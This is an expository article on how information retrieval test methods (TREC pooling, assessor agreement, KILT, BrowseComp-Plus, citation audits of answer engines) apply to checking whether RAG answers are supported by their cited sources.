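# Using information retrieval evaluation to test whether generated answers are supported by their sources

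## How search systems are tested, and what attribution asks

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding the documents in a large collection that help with someone's question. For most of the field's history, search systems returned a list of documents. Many now retrieve documents, use a language model to write an answer from them, and attach citations to the answer's sentences. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The citations are meant to let readers check the answer, but the cited page may contain a different claim or nothing on the subject.

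People test whether sources support generated answers for different reasons. A developer choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better. A reader or regulator wants to know how often a cited source supports the claim, which requires a score that can be interpreted without comparing systems. Human judging is also slow and expensive, so researchers want to reuse existing judgments to test future systems. Retrieval researchers have worked on the same three needs for search engines since the 1950s. Because of how they build their tests, their methods work well for comparing systems, fairly well for reusing judgments, and badly for producing absolute scores.

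### Test collections

A test collection consists of a set of documents, a set of information needs called topics, and relevance judgments, which record the documents that answer each topic. A small example might have five documents and one topic, "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" Document A is a visitor guide that gives the height. B is a news report about a new antenna that made the tower taller. C is a history of the 1889 World's Fair that never mentions the height, D describes the replica in Las Vegas, and E is an engineering article about the ironwork that gives the height in passing. The person judging relevance, called an assessor, reads all five and marks A, B and E as relevant.

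Two search systems each return three documents for this topic. System 1 returns A, C and B, and System 2 returns D, C and E. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Two of System 1's three documents are relevant, so its precision is 2/3, while System 2's is 1/3. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a system retrieves, and in this example each system's recall equals its precision. A real test averages such scores over dozens of topics. Researchers call one system's output on all the topics a run. Once the judgments exist, anyone can score a new run in seconds without asking the assessor again.

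The design dates from the early 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon worked on it at Cranfield in England. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes how Cleverdon built the Cranfield II collection. He took about 200 recent research papers, mostly on aeronautics, and asked their authors to write down the question each paper addressed. The authors then rated every reference in their own paper for relevance to that question, on a scale of one to five. Cleverdon's students checked all 1,400 documents against every question, of which there were a little over 220, and went back to the authors with anything the reference lists had missed, so the relevance judgments were complete.

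Research collections stayed small because researchers insisted on knowing every relevant document, which nobody could do for a collection of realistic size. Commercial systems, meanwhile, were searching hundreds of thousands of documents by the mid-1970s. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run every year since 1992, made larger test collections practical. NIST hands out documents and topics, research teams send back their search results, called runs, and NIST's assessors judge the documents the teams found. The first TREC collections held between 500,000 and a million documents. TREC divides its work into shared tasks called tracks. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports that the track on retrieval-augmented generation was the most popular by 2025.

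### Pooling, and the documents nobody reads

TREC made large test collections practical through pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. Each team submits its runs in order of priority for judging. NIST selects the same number of runs from each team. For each topic, it combines the top documents from those runs (for many years, the top 100 from each) into a pool and removes duplicates. The assessor, generally the person who wrote the topic, labels every document in the pool. The documents are sorted by identifier, so their order doesn't reveal how highly any system ranked them. Assessors don't read documents outside the pool, and the scoring software counts those as not relevant.

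Pooling still leaves a lot of documents to judge. Over TREC's first eight years, the pools for its main task averaged 1,464 documents per topic. For 50 topics, that makes about 73,000 judgments a year, which Sanderson calculates would take one person about 75 days.

Some unread documents are relevant, so counting them all as irrelevant distorts the scores, as the toy collection shows. Suppose the pool takes only the top two documents from each system. System 1 contributes A and C, System 2 contributes D and C, and the assessor never sees B or E. Only A now counts as relevant, so System 1 falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and System 2 falls from 1/3 to zero. System 1 still ranks above System 2. A year later, a third system returns B, E and A, a perfect list, but it only ties with System 1 at 1/3 because B and E were never in the pool.

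Relevance judgments are reusable if they fairly score a system that did not contribute to them. Pools do miss relevant documents. When Donna Harman, who led TREC in its early years, had assessors read on from rank 101 to rank 200, they found 11 percent more relevant documents in the second TREC and 21 percent more in the third. But missing documents do little harm to a comparison if every system loses about equally. Harman and, separately, Justin Zobel found that the missing documents were concentrated in topics that already had many relevant ones, and were spread roughly evenly across runs.

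Zobel's method, published in 1998, is now the standard way to test this. It deletes from the judgments the relevant documents that only one run contributed to the pool, as if that run had never been submitted, and then scores the run again. If the score hardly changes, a new run of the same kind would probably have been scored fairly too. Soboroff and Awad report that, for the TREC-5 collection, a run's unique finds accounted for 0.5 percent of its score on average and 3.5 percent at most. For TREC-3 the average was 2.2 percent. Because runs from the same team tend to retrieve much the same documents, later users made the test stricter by removing everything that only that team contributed. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees also scores all the runs under both sets of judgments and checks how far the removed team's runs drop in the ranking. She reports that a TREC collection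 built in 2017 proved less reusable than hoped because it had too few judgments.

The best-known failure came in 2005. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, examined a TREC collection of just over a million news stories, with pools made from the top 55 documents of each of 50 runs. One run, from the company Sabir Research, was about average in quality but searched in an unusual way. Its queries came from the vocabulary of documents that assessors had marked relevant in an older collection on the same topics, and hardly depended on the wording of the topic. The run put 2,750 documents into the pools, including 405 relevant ones that no other run had contributed. It scored 0.266 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents high in the list, but would have scored 0.202 without those 405 documents.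 If the same system had first been tested a year later, after the pools were fixed, its score would have been nearly a quarter too low.

Buckley and colleagues attributed the problem to the size of the collection. Most search systems rank documents that contain the words of the topic's title highest. In a small collection, those documents run out before the pool is full, leaving room for other kinds of relevant document, but in a large collection they fill the pool. For 48 of the 50 topics, title words appeared more often in the relevant documents of the 2005 collection than in those of the older, smaller one. As a collection grows, a pool of fixed depth therefore becomes more biased against systems that search differently from the ones that built it.

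The same paper points out a weakness in the removal test, which can detect a bias only if at least one participant is free of it. TREC's collections of 25 million web pages were tilted even more heavily toward title words, yet the 2005 collection looked reusable in the test, with an average change of only 3.9 percent, because nearly all the runs had searched by title words.

### When assessors disagree

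Another weakness of relevance judgments is that people can interpret the same request differently. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1950s, before Cleverdon built Cranfield II, when two groups compared library catalogs on 98 requests. Each group judged relevance for itself, and they discovered that they had read the requests quite differently. People still disagree in this way. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the query "dog day afternoon meaning", which could be about the phrase or the film of that name. If the labels depend on who does the labeling, the scores may be unreliable.

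Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran the study that most researchers cite on this point, first published as Voorhees (1998). She used the topics of TREC-4. The assessor who wrote each topic had already judged its pool of documents. Two more assessors then independently judged up to 200 of the documents the first had called relevant and up to 200 of the rest, which gave three complete sets of judgments for each of 48 topics. Fourteen assessors took part in all, according to *Experiment 1*, a NIST slide about the study.

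The opinions differed a good deal. Overlap measures agreement as the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a later analysis of Voorhees's data, reports overlaps of 0.421 and 0.494 with the original assessor. These figures overstate agreement because the re-judged sample contained most of the relevant documents and only a small part of the others. Extrapolated to the whole pool, they fall to 0.295 and 0.350.

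The other common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their own frequency of labels but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 2012 analysis has the numbers for a worked example. For every 1,000 documents in the TREC-4 pools, the original assessor and the first of the two later ones would have labeled them like this:

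| | Later assessor: relevant | Later assessor: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Original assessor: relevant** | 42 | 40 |
| **Original assessor: not relevant** | 48 | 870 |

They agree on 42 + 870 = 912 documents, so pₒ is 0.912. The original assessor calls only 8.2 percent of documents relevant and the later one 9.0 percent. Two people labeling at random at those rates would both say "relevant" for 0.082 × 0.090 = 0.007 of the documents and both say "not relevant" for 0.918 × 0.910 = 0.835 of them. That makes pₑ about 0.843, and kappa is (0.912 − 0.843) / (1 − 0.843) = 0.44. Most of the 91 percent agreement came from clearly irrelevant documents. The same thing can happen when nearly every item deserves a "yes", so a raw percentage of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is.

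Voorhees then asked whether any of this changed the outcome of the evaluation. With three opinions per topic, one can put together a great many alternative sets of judgments by picking one assessor's labels for each topic. She ranked the TREC-4 runs under different combinations and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Sanderson gives the formula:

τ = 2(n_C − n_D) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of systems, n_C is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, and n_D is the number of pairs in opposite order. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighboring systems, 44 pairs agree and τ = 2 × (44 − 1) / 90 = 0.96. If they differ only by a swap of the best and worst systems, 17 pairs are reversed and τ drops to 0.24.

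NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean tau of 0.938 across Voorhees's judgment sets, which means that about three in a hundred pairs of systems changed order when the assessors changed. Parry and colleagues list a lower tau of 0.890 for the study, which would mean five or six pairs in a hundred. By either figure, the ranking changed little, even though the assessors shared well under half of their relevant documents. Results were similar for other sets of topics, measures and kinds of assessor.

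This is partly because a strict assessor lowers the scores of all the systems on a topic together, and averaging over dozens of topics smooths out much of the remaining variation. A 1960s experiment by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton points to another reason. Their judges disagreed mostly about documents far down the lists, which the usual measures give little weight, and agreed more about those at the top.

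The result justifies comparing systems. If System 1 beats System 2 by a clear margin under one assessor, it will very probably do so under another. But the result does not justify treating the score itself as a fact about the system. Voorhees writes in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the absolute value of a measure is "not meaningful", that it changes when the assessor changes, and that comparing scores from different years' collections is invalid. The same logic might justify a claim that one system's citations support its sentences more often than another's, but not a claim that 70 percent of a system's sentences have support. Even the comparison would need its own evidence, because Voorhees studied whether documents were relevant to topics, and labels for whether a passage supports a sentence might behave differently.

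The comparative claim has limits too. A common rule of thumb, which goes back to Voorhees, treats two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent. But a swap between the two best systems lowers tau as much as a swap between the two worst, and people who run evaluations mostly care about the best. Rankings can also depend on the assessors. Sanderson describes a study by Peter Bailey and others in which two groups of subject experts produced similar rankings, while judges without the expertise produced a different one. Assessors are apparently interchangeable only if they are all competent to judge.

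Parry and colleagues provide the most useful recent check, because their material looks more like what RAG systems are tested on: short passages, four grades of relevance, and queries with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged passages for the 43 topics of a 2019 TREC collection. Their agreement with the original assessors was poor, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades and around 0.3 when the grades were collapsed into two. The ranking of systems stayed much the same, with a tau of 0.897, but the systems that did move were disproportionately those built on large language models or trained on their output. For instance, GPT-4o did significantly worse under the new labels when it re-ordered the results of a simple keyword search.

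They also scored the human judges as if they were search systems. The re-judgers' pooled opinions scored about 0.81 against the original labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of the top ten results. The best automatic systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80. When systems come this close to the level of agreement between competent people, a higher score may only mean that a system better imitates one assessor's opinions, and the test can no longer show which system is better.

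### Relevance, support, truth and use

Attribution is the link between a statement in an answer and the source cited for it. Judging that link differs from judging relevance, and it involves several questions that are easy to confuse. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, a system might answer the question about the tower's height with "The Eiffel Tower is 324 meters tall" and cite document A, the visitor guide, which was printed in 2019 and contains the passage "With its antennas, the tower rises to 324 meters."

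The document is relevant to the topic, since someone who asks how tall the tower is would want this passage. It also fully supports the sentence, meaning that the cited text states or implies everything the sentence says. If the sentence had added that the tower was finished in 1889, support would be partial, because the passage has no date. The sentence is nevertheless false, because a new antenna raised the tower to 330 meters in March 2022. Nobody can tell from the text whether the system used the document. The figure of 324 meters is all over the web, so the language model may well have picked it up in training, written the sentence from memory and attached the guide afterward as a plausible source.

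So a relevant document can fully support a false sentence that the system may not have taken from it. If the system had written "330 meters" and cited the same guide, the sentence would be true but the citation would fail, and an assessor who knew the correct height would have to resist giving credit for it. If the system had kept "324 meters" but cited document B, the news report about the antenna, the citation would point to perhaps the most relevant document in the collection, yet that document contradicts the sentence. This last case matters when testing citations with existing relevance judgments, because a label marking B as relevant to the topic is correct but doesn't show whether B supports a particular claim.

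In TREC's current practice, as Soboroff and Awad describe it, systems must cite documents for each sentence they generate, and an assessor decides whether the cited document is relevant and whether it supports the sentence. Only sentences that pass both checks can earn credit for the facts a good answer should contain. A fabricated claim will normally fail because the document it cites will be irrelevant or will not support it. But the assessors do not check whether the sentence is true, or whether another document would have supported it. Soboroff and Awad call this "a limited level of hallucination capture", and add that shuffling an answer's sentences would not change its score.

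Testing only for support is practical because an assessor can judge it from the sentence and the passage alone. Checking whether the sentence is true requires outside knowledge, sometimes a lot of it. To find out whether the system used the document, the assessor needs access to the system, for example to see whether the answer changes when someone removes or alters it.

Support judgments are still much harder to reuse than relevance judgments. A relevance judgment applies to a topic and a document, which both stay the same from year to year, so it can be reused when a later system retrieves the same document for that topic. But a support judgment applies to a generated sentence and a document, and the next system will write a different sentence. Pooling cannot help much when almost every item is new. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge that the present methods in their own tracks "do not create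 reusable test collections", because there is no established way to match newly generated text against text that assessors have already judged.

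## Reusing existing relevance judgments to score generated answers

Testing a new answer system would take the least work if it could be scored with judgments that assessors have already made. Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* why this is harder than it is for a search engine. A search engine ranks a finite collection, while a language model in effect chooses from the infinite set of all possible texts. They argue that because the model's output "may be novel every time", the usual rule of counting unjudged items as not relevant does not give a helpful score.

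### One document, many sentences

In the Eiffel Tower example, the visitor guide contains the passage "With its antennas, the tower rises to 324 meters." If two search systems both return the guide, the same relevance judgment can be used to score both of them and any later system that returns it.

Suppose two answer systems cite the guide. System 1 writes "The Eiffel Tower is 324 meters tall." System 2 writes "Not counting its antennas, the Eiffel Tower is 324 meters tall." The assessor has to judge each sentence separately, because the guide supports the first and contradicts the second. A year later, System 3 cites the guide for "Antennas included, the tower reaches 324 meters." The guide supports this sentence too, but neither stored judgment is about it.

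If unjudged pairs count as unsupported, System 3 scores zero, and so would a System 4 that makes everything up. Missing judgments lower a new system's score far more here than in a good search collection, and the test can't rank two new systems against each other. Leaving out the unjudged pairs doesn't help, since hardly any pairs would remain. Copying the label from the most similar judged sentence is risky, because the sentences from Systems 1 and 2 differ by one short phrase but should have opposite labels.

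The work also grows with every system. A test with 50 topics, 40 runs, ten sentences per answer and one citation per sentence would produce 20,000 pairs to judge, almost none of which would help to score run 41. Gienapp and colleagues recommend storing each judgment with the text that the assessor saw, because a generated answer, unlike a document, has no permanent identifier. However, storing the text doesn't extend the judgment to new text.

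Laura Dietz, in *Knowing When we Know the RAG System Works*, also concludes that "per-response judgments are not reusable". Her post summarizes what a working group on evaluation discussed at a seminar on RAG. The seminar's full report is *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, 2026). Dietz adds that going back to judgments of documents doesn't solve the problem, because two equally good answers can differ in wording, order and sources.

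Researchers have tried to reuse old relevance judgments by comparing a generated answer with a passage that assessors have already judged, or by checking whether the document it cites already has a relevance label.

### Comparing answers with judged passages

Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Clarke (2024), in *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers*, score an answer by how much it resembles a passage that assessors marked relevant. They convert both texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's list *a* and the passage's list *p*:

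sim(a, p) = (a · p) / (‖a‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the overall size of each list, so only their direction matters. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and the score falls as they diverge. A computer can calculate the score for any new answer without an assessor.

They tested the method on the TREC Deep Learning collections of 2019 and 2020, which have 43 and 54 queries, with many passages per query graded from 0 to 3. They also used 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and 8.8 million short passages. More than 93 percent of the queries there have only one passage marked relevant. They repeated the work with three kinds of embedding. As a first check, they confirmed that passages with high grades resembled each other more than they resembled passages with low grades.

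Arabzadeh and colleagues next checked the method on search runs that teams had submitted to TREC and that already had an official ranking. A run that returned the judged passage itself would get a perfect similarity of 1, which no generated answer could realistically match. They therefore measured the similarity between each top-graded passage and the first passage in the run's list that was not identical to it. The resulting ranking of runs correlated with the official one, with a statistically significant Kendall's tau. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with dozens of runs a tau far below the customary 0.9 can be significant. It also covers only retrieved passages, since no official ranking exists for generated answers.

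For generated answers, the researchers had to judge the results by what one would expect. They had four chat models answer the queries: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They also prompted each model to give wrong answers, and called these versions "liars". When asked whether goldfish grow, the GPT-4 liar answered that they stay the same size from birth to death, and the smaller Llama 2 liar described them as "tiny, immortal humans" under a curse. As expected, the honest versions' answers resembled the relevant passages more than the liars' answers did. The order of the honest models changed between query sets. The larger Llama 2 came first on the 2019 queries, just ahead of GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 came first on the 2020 queries.

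Arabzadeh and colleagues then dropped the human judgments and compared each MS MARCO answer with the top passage from each of 12 search methods. The order of the models hardly changed with the choice of method. This is convenient but a little worrying, because if almost any plausible search result gives the same order, the score may mostly reflect topic and style. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula and one of the 12 methods, put a passage marked relevant at the top for fewer than one query in five, though some of its other top passages were surely relevant too.

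Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, tested the method more directly. They used the same two TREC collections, with 9,260 and 11,386 judgments, and sorted each query's passages into best known, acceptable and unacceptable. They then took two passages from different groups and a third from the best group as a reference. They checked whether the passage closer to the reference was the one human assessors had graded higher. Similarity agreed with the assessors more often than three methods in which a language model graded each passage on its own: yes-or-no relevance, graded relevance, and a count of the subtopics covered. Similarity also produced no ties, while yes-or-no relevance produced many. The best method had GPT-4 compare two passages directly, in both orders, and counted a tie if GPT-4's choice changed with the order.

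The same paper applied these methods to the four chat models and their lying versions. Similarity scores again ranked every honest model above its lying version. Direct comparison also showed that, on the 2020 queries, GPT-4's answer almost always beat a passage from the best group. A similarity score can't show this, because an answer that is better than the reference must differ from it and may lose points as a result. Similarity scoring therefore becomes less useful as systems improve, and current models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of early 2024.

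For attribution, the more basic problem is that an answer can resemble a relevant passage without being supported by it. The chat models in these experiments answered from memory and cited nothing. If a system did cite sources, replacing them all with random web pages would leave its score unchanged, because the calculation uses only the answer and the reference passage. Even if each sentence were compared with the document it cites, the two could be very similar and still contradict each other. "Not counting its antennas, the Eiffel Tower is 324 meters tall" shares its subject, its number and most of its vocabulary with the guide's passage. The liars were easier to detect because they got the whole answer wrong and the scores were averaged over many queries. A citation often fails because of a single date or qualifier, which changes much less of the text. Arabzadeh and Clarke deliberately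 leave out correctness and propose checking it with a separate component.

### Counting citations to labeled evidence

The other approach scores an answer by its citations, regardless of its wording. Annotators label the documents that contain the evidence for each question, and a citation counts as correct if it points to one of those documents. Like relevance judgments, these labels can be reused to score any later system that searches the same collection.

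*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early large benchmark of this kind. It combines 11 existing datasets, with about 3.2 million examples of question answering, fact checking, dialogue and other tasks, and ties them all to one copy of Wikipedia from August 2019 with 5.9 million articles. Each example includes its provenance, the passages that contain the evidence for its answer. The original datasets had used different versions of Wikipedia, so the researchers used a program to find the closest match to each passage in the new copy. They dropped examples with poor matches from the test data, which removed an average of 18 percent of it, excluding one type of task.

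KILT scores evidence by the page. If an answer needs R pages, R-precision is the fraction of those pages that appear in the first R the system returns. The combined KILT score gives credit for an answer only when R-precision is 1. If a question has one labeled page, a correct answer gets no credit when the system ranks a different page first.

This requirement greatly lowers scores. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, the best baseline answered 44.4 percent correctly but earned credit for only 32.7 percent, so for roughly one question in nine it was right without ranking the labeled page first. On HotpotQA, where every question needs two pages, its score fell from 27.0 to 3.2 percent. The requirement can also change which system wins. In fact checking, a system whose retriever and writer were trained separately was slightly more accurate than one that trained them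 together, at 86.7 against 86.3 percent. When the evidence also had to be right, the separately trained system scored lower, at 47.7 against 53.5 percent.

Petroni and colleagues knew that their labels were incomplete, because Natural Questions originally listed one Wikipedia page per question and other pages often contain the same fact. They hired crowd workers to read passages found by four retrieval systems, and added a passage when at least two of three workers thought it sufficient. The average number of pages per question rose from 1 to 1.57, so scoring against the original labels would have marked many good citations as wrong. The workers' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.3, and only 0.1 for ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for long explanations. The researchers obtained evidence for just 600 of the 2,000 ELI5 test questions they tried. The method apparently suits short factual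 answers much better than the free-form text that answer engines produce.

KILT also can't detect whether a system used the page it cites. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the page could come from a separate system that had no part in writing the answer.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) applies the approach to research agents, which are language models that search many times before answering. It uses questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 hard questions with short, checkable answers. Agents normally answer these using the live web, where the pages and the search engine keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, so that every agent searches the same material.

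A later version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about a publication on bread making to illustrate how the dataset was built. The clues include that one of the publication's three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal and that another holds a PhD. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search for a web page that confirmed each clue. This failed for 124 questions, and broken or unreadable pages eliminated another 137. For the remaining 1,005, student annotators marked the text that justified each clue and checked that the pages together answered the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of these questions, 830 passed. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours, and their labels agreed over 80 percent of the time in spot checks.

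The researchers also added distractors to the collection to make the search difficult. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the distractors are the Google results for those queries. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer itself, and about 76 distractors.

The table shows results from the 2025 paper for five agents, all using the same search engine. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are labeled as evidence, and citation recall is the share of documents labeled as evidence that the agent cites.

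| Agent | Correct answers | Answers with citations | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 56.2% |
| Opus 4 | 36.1% | 86.1% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 90.2% | 20.0% | 6.6% |

Because the collection is fixed, researchers can separate the agent's effect on results from that of its search engine. When GPT-5 used BM25 instead, its citation precision dropped from 83.4 to 71.8 percent. *CORE* (2026) reuses the released evidence judgments to evaluate a newer search method on all 830 questions.

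o3 seems to cite more accurately than GPT-5, but its citation precision must exclude answers without citations, because its average could not exceed 78 percent if they counted as zero. Counting them as zero would put o3 at about 72 percent and GPT-5 at about 82, reversing their order.

o3 may have another advantage, because it found most of the candidate evidence in the first place. If it tends to land on the same pages when it answers the questions as a contestant, more of its citations will have labels. This resembles the advantage that a search run gains by contributing to the pool. The scores alone can't show how much of o3's lead comes from careful citing and how much from this head start.

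A label also applies to the whole question, so it gives little information about whether a document supports a particular sentence. In the bread example, the West Bengal professor's staff page is an evidence document, so an agent could cite it for the claim that a different author holds a PhD and the citation would still count as correct. Citation precision here measures whether the agent cites useful documents for the question, which is closer to relevance than to support.

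### Good evidence without a label

The opposite error happens when a cited document supports the answer but has no label. Chen and colleagues checked that their labeled documents were sufficient to answer the questions. Given all the labeled documents for each question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents also contained the answers to the rest. But the labels may still be incomplete, because other documents in the collection may support the same answers.

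Adding millions of general web pages made the collection almost a hundred times larger, and the share of labeled evidence in the best retriever's top 100 results fell from 47.7 to 37.6 percent. Some of that drop could be due to missing labels, since the new pages were unlabeled and might have contained evidence. But Qwen3-32B also answered fewer questions correctly with that retriever, 7.1 percent instead of 10.4, so the new pages seem to have hurt more than they helped. The ranking of the retrievers stayed the same.

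That is reassuring about general web pages, but the distractors are more likely to contain missed evidence because they come from searches for parts of the same questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which used the benchmark to test a different way of publishing web content, left the distractors out because they "cannot be verified as non-contributing". It also found that the answer to a typical question appears in two documents, and the answers to some questions in as many as ten. Any one of these documents is enough, but an agent that cites only one loses recall for omitting the others.

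Some questions have more than one right answer. *FineVerify* (2026), a paper about having search agents check their own work, used its method to flag suspicious cases among 200 of the questions. Two reviewers confirmed ten errors, including questions with several valid answers. A document that supports one of the other valid answers may well have no label.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026), which tested four retrievers, from simple keyword search to a much stronger hybrid, on 858 conversational questions with labeled evidence documents. When none of a retriever's top five documents for a question was labeled as evidence, a language model judged whether they contained the answer anyway. It judged that they did in 28 percent of these cases for the weakest retriever and 72 percent for the strongest.

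For a question about why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars, the retriever found a document with the same explanation, word for word, as the labeled one, but the benchmark counted it as a negative. Such cases were common. With the second-strongest retriever, 41 percent of the unlabeled answers came from documents that the benchmark's builders had included as distractors for the same question. BrowseComp-Plus collects its distractors in a broadly similar way.

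Because a language model might be too generous as a judge, Kochergin and Konovalov checked its labels in several ways. A small model could answer 62 to 67 percent of the questions correctly from these supposedly useless documents, but only 1 percent without them. When they repeated the test on a benchmark with human-labeled evidence and no added distractors, the share rose from 23 percent with the weakest retrievers to about 40 percent with the strongest. The judges disagreed about many individual cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the trend was the same with all of them. The study covers sets of retrieved documents, and the effect on individual citations could be larger or smaller.

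These labels miss more of the good evidence as retrieval improves, which matters more than how much they miss overall. They therefore penalize the better systems most, whereas the gaps in a good pool hurt all systems about equally. Kochergin and Konovalov examined 258 comparisons that a study might report about when systems should decline to answer. Replacing the old labels with judgments of the documents' content changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them, and 13 reversed outright. They recommend judging the content of what each system retrieves, which would make the comparisons fairer but require new judgments for every new system. Researchers had hoped to avoid that expense by reusing the old judgments.

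## Human audits of citations in live answer engines

If every new system needs new judgments, evaluators don't need a fixed collection. They can ask a public answer engine questions and have people check each statement in its answers against the page it cites. Such an audit measures support directly and tests the products people use. But it only works if the readers all apply the same definition of support.

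### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition, "Attributable to Identified Sources", that later work has built on. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". The paper's example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out. The paragraph never gives his age, but the statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a reader can work it out from the two dates. The test does not assess whether the source is reliable or the statement is true.

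A system might also write "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and what time is meant. Annotators therefore work in two steps. They first see the answer and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they understand everything in the answer. If they do, they see the source and say whether it supports all of the information. An answer fails this second step if even one detail has been altered. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source during the first step, because readers who have seen it tend to forgive a vague answer.

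Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad tried this on the output of systems that answered questions, summarized news and described tables, with five people judging each item. On the second step, pairs of annotators gave the same label 88 to 92 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle more than two judges, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Agreement on relevance at TREC-4 was much lower, with a kappa of about 0.44.

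However, the annotators had trained together, and they agreed partly because they were lenient in the same ways. When two of the researchers judged 50 items from each of two tasks, the annotators' alpha with them was only 0.54 and 0.61. The researchers were stricter about ambiguity. For example, they failed an answer about the singer John Mayer because the source called him only "mayer".

The labels separated good systems from bad ones. One model's answers were both understandable and attributable about 86 percent of the time when it saw the source, but only 15 percent of the time when it didn't. Yet of the understandable summaries that journalists had written for their own news articles, only 54 percent were judged attributable. A score well below 100 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how human writers would score on the same task.

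### Four engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied the definition to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. In February and March 2023 they collected each engine's answers to 1,450 queries from 12 sets. The sets included real Google searches, how-to queries, debate topics, essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, and questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They sent some of the Reddit questions to the engines as soon as they were posted, so that the engines could not copy replies from a thread that a search engine had already indexed.

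Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged the answers. Each answer took about four minutes and cost about one dollar to judge. The workers rated how fluent and useful the answer was, and removed sentences that made no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" They kept even obvious claims, since readers differ in what they find obvious. They then labeled each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and judged whether the pages cited for a sentence together fully supported it.

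Two scores come out of these labels. Citation recall is the share of the remaining sentences that their citations, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work:

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that partially support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

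Suppose an engine writes "The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, is 324 meters tall" and cites a visitor guide for the height and a history of the World's Fair for the year. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count, and recall and precision are both 1. If the engine also cites an article on the Las Vegas replica, precision drops to 2/3. The rule avoids penalizing engines for combining sources, but it can penalize them for adding better evidence. If the third citation is instead an encyclopedia page that gives both facts, the first two stop counting because one page now supports the whole sentence, and precision falls from 1 to 1/3.

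One worker judged each answer, except for a random 250 that three workers judged. On these 250, pairs of workers agreed on 82 percent of the citation labels. Liu and colleagues call this high agreement but did not correct it for chance. If about three-quarters of the citations deserved the label "full support", as the results suggest, workers labeling at random in that proportion would agree on roughly 60 percent, which puts kappa near 0.55. This level of agreement is respectable, but it leaves any individual label far from certain.

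| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

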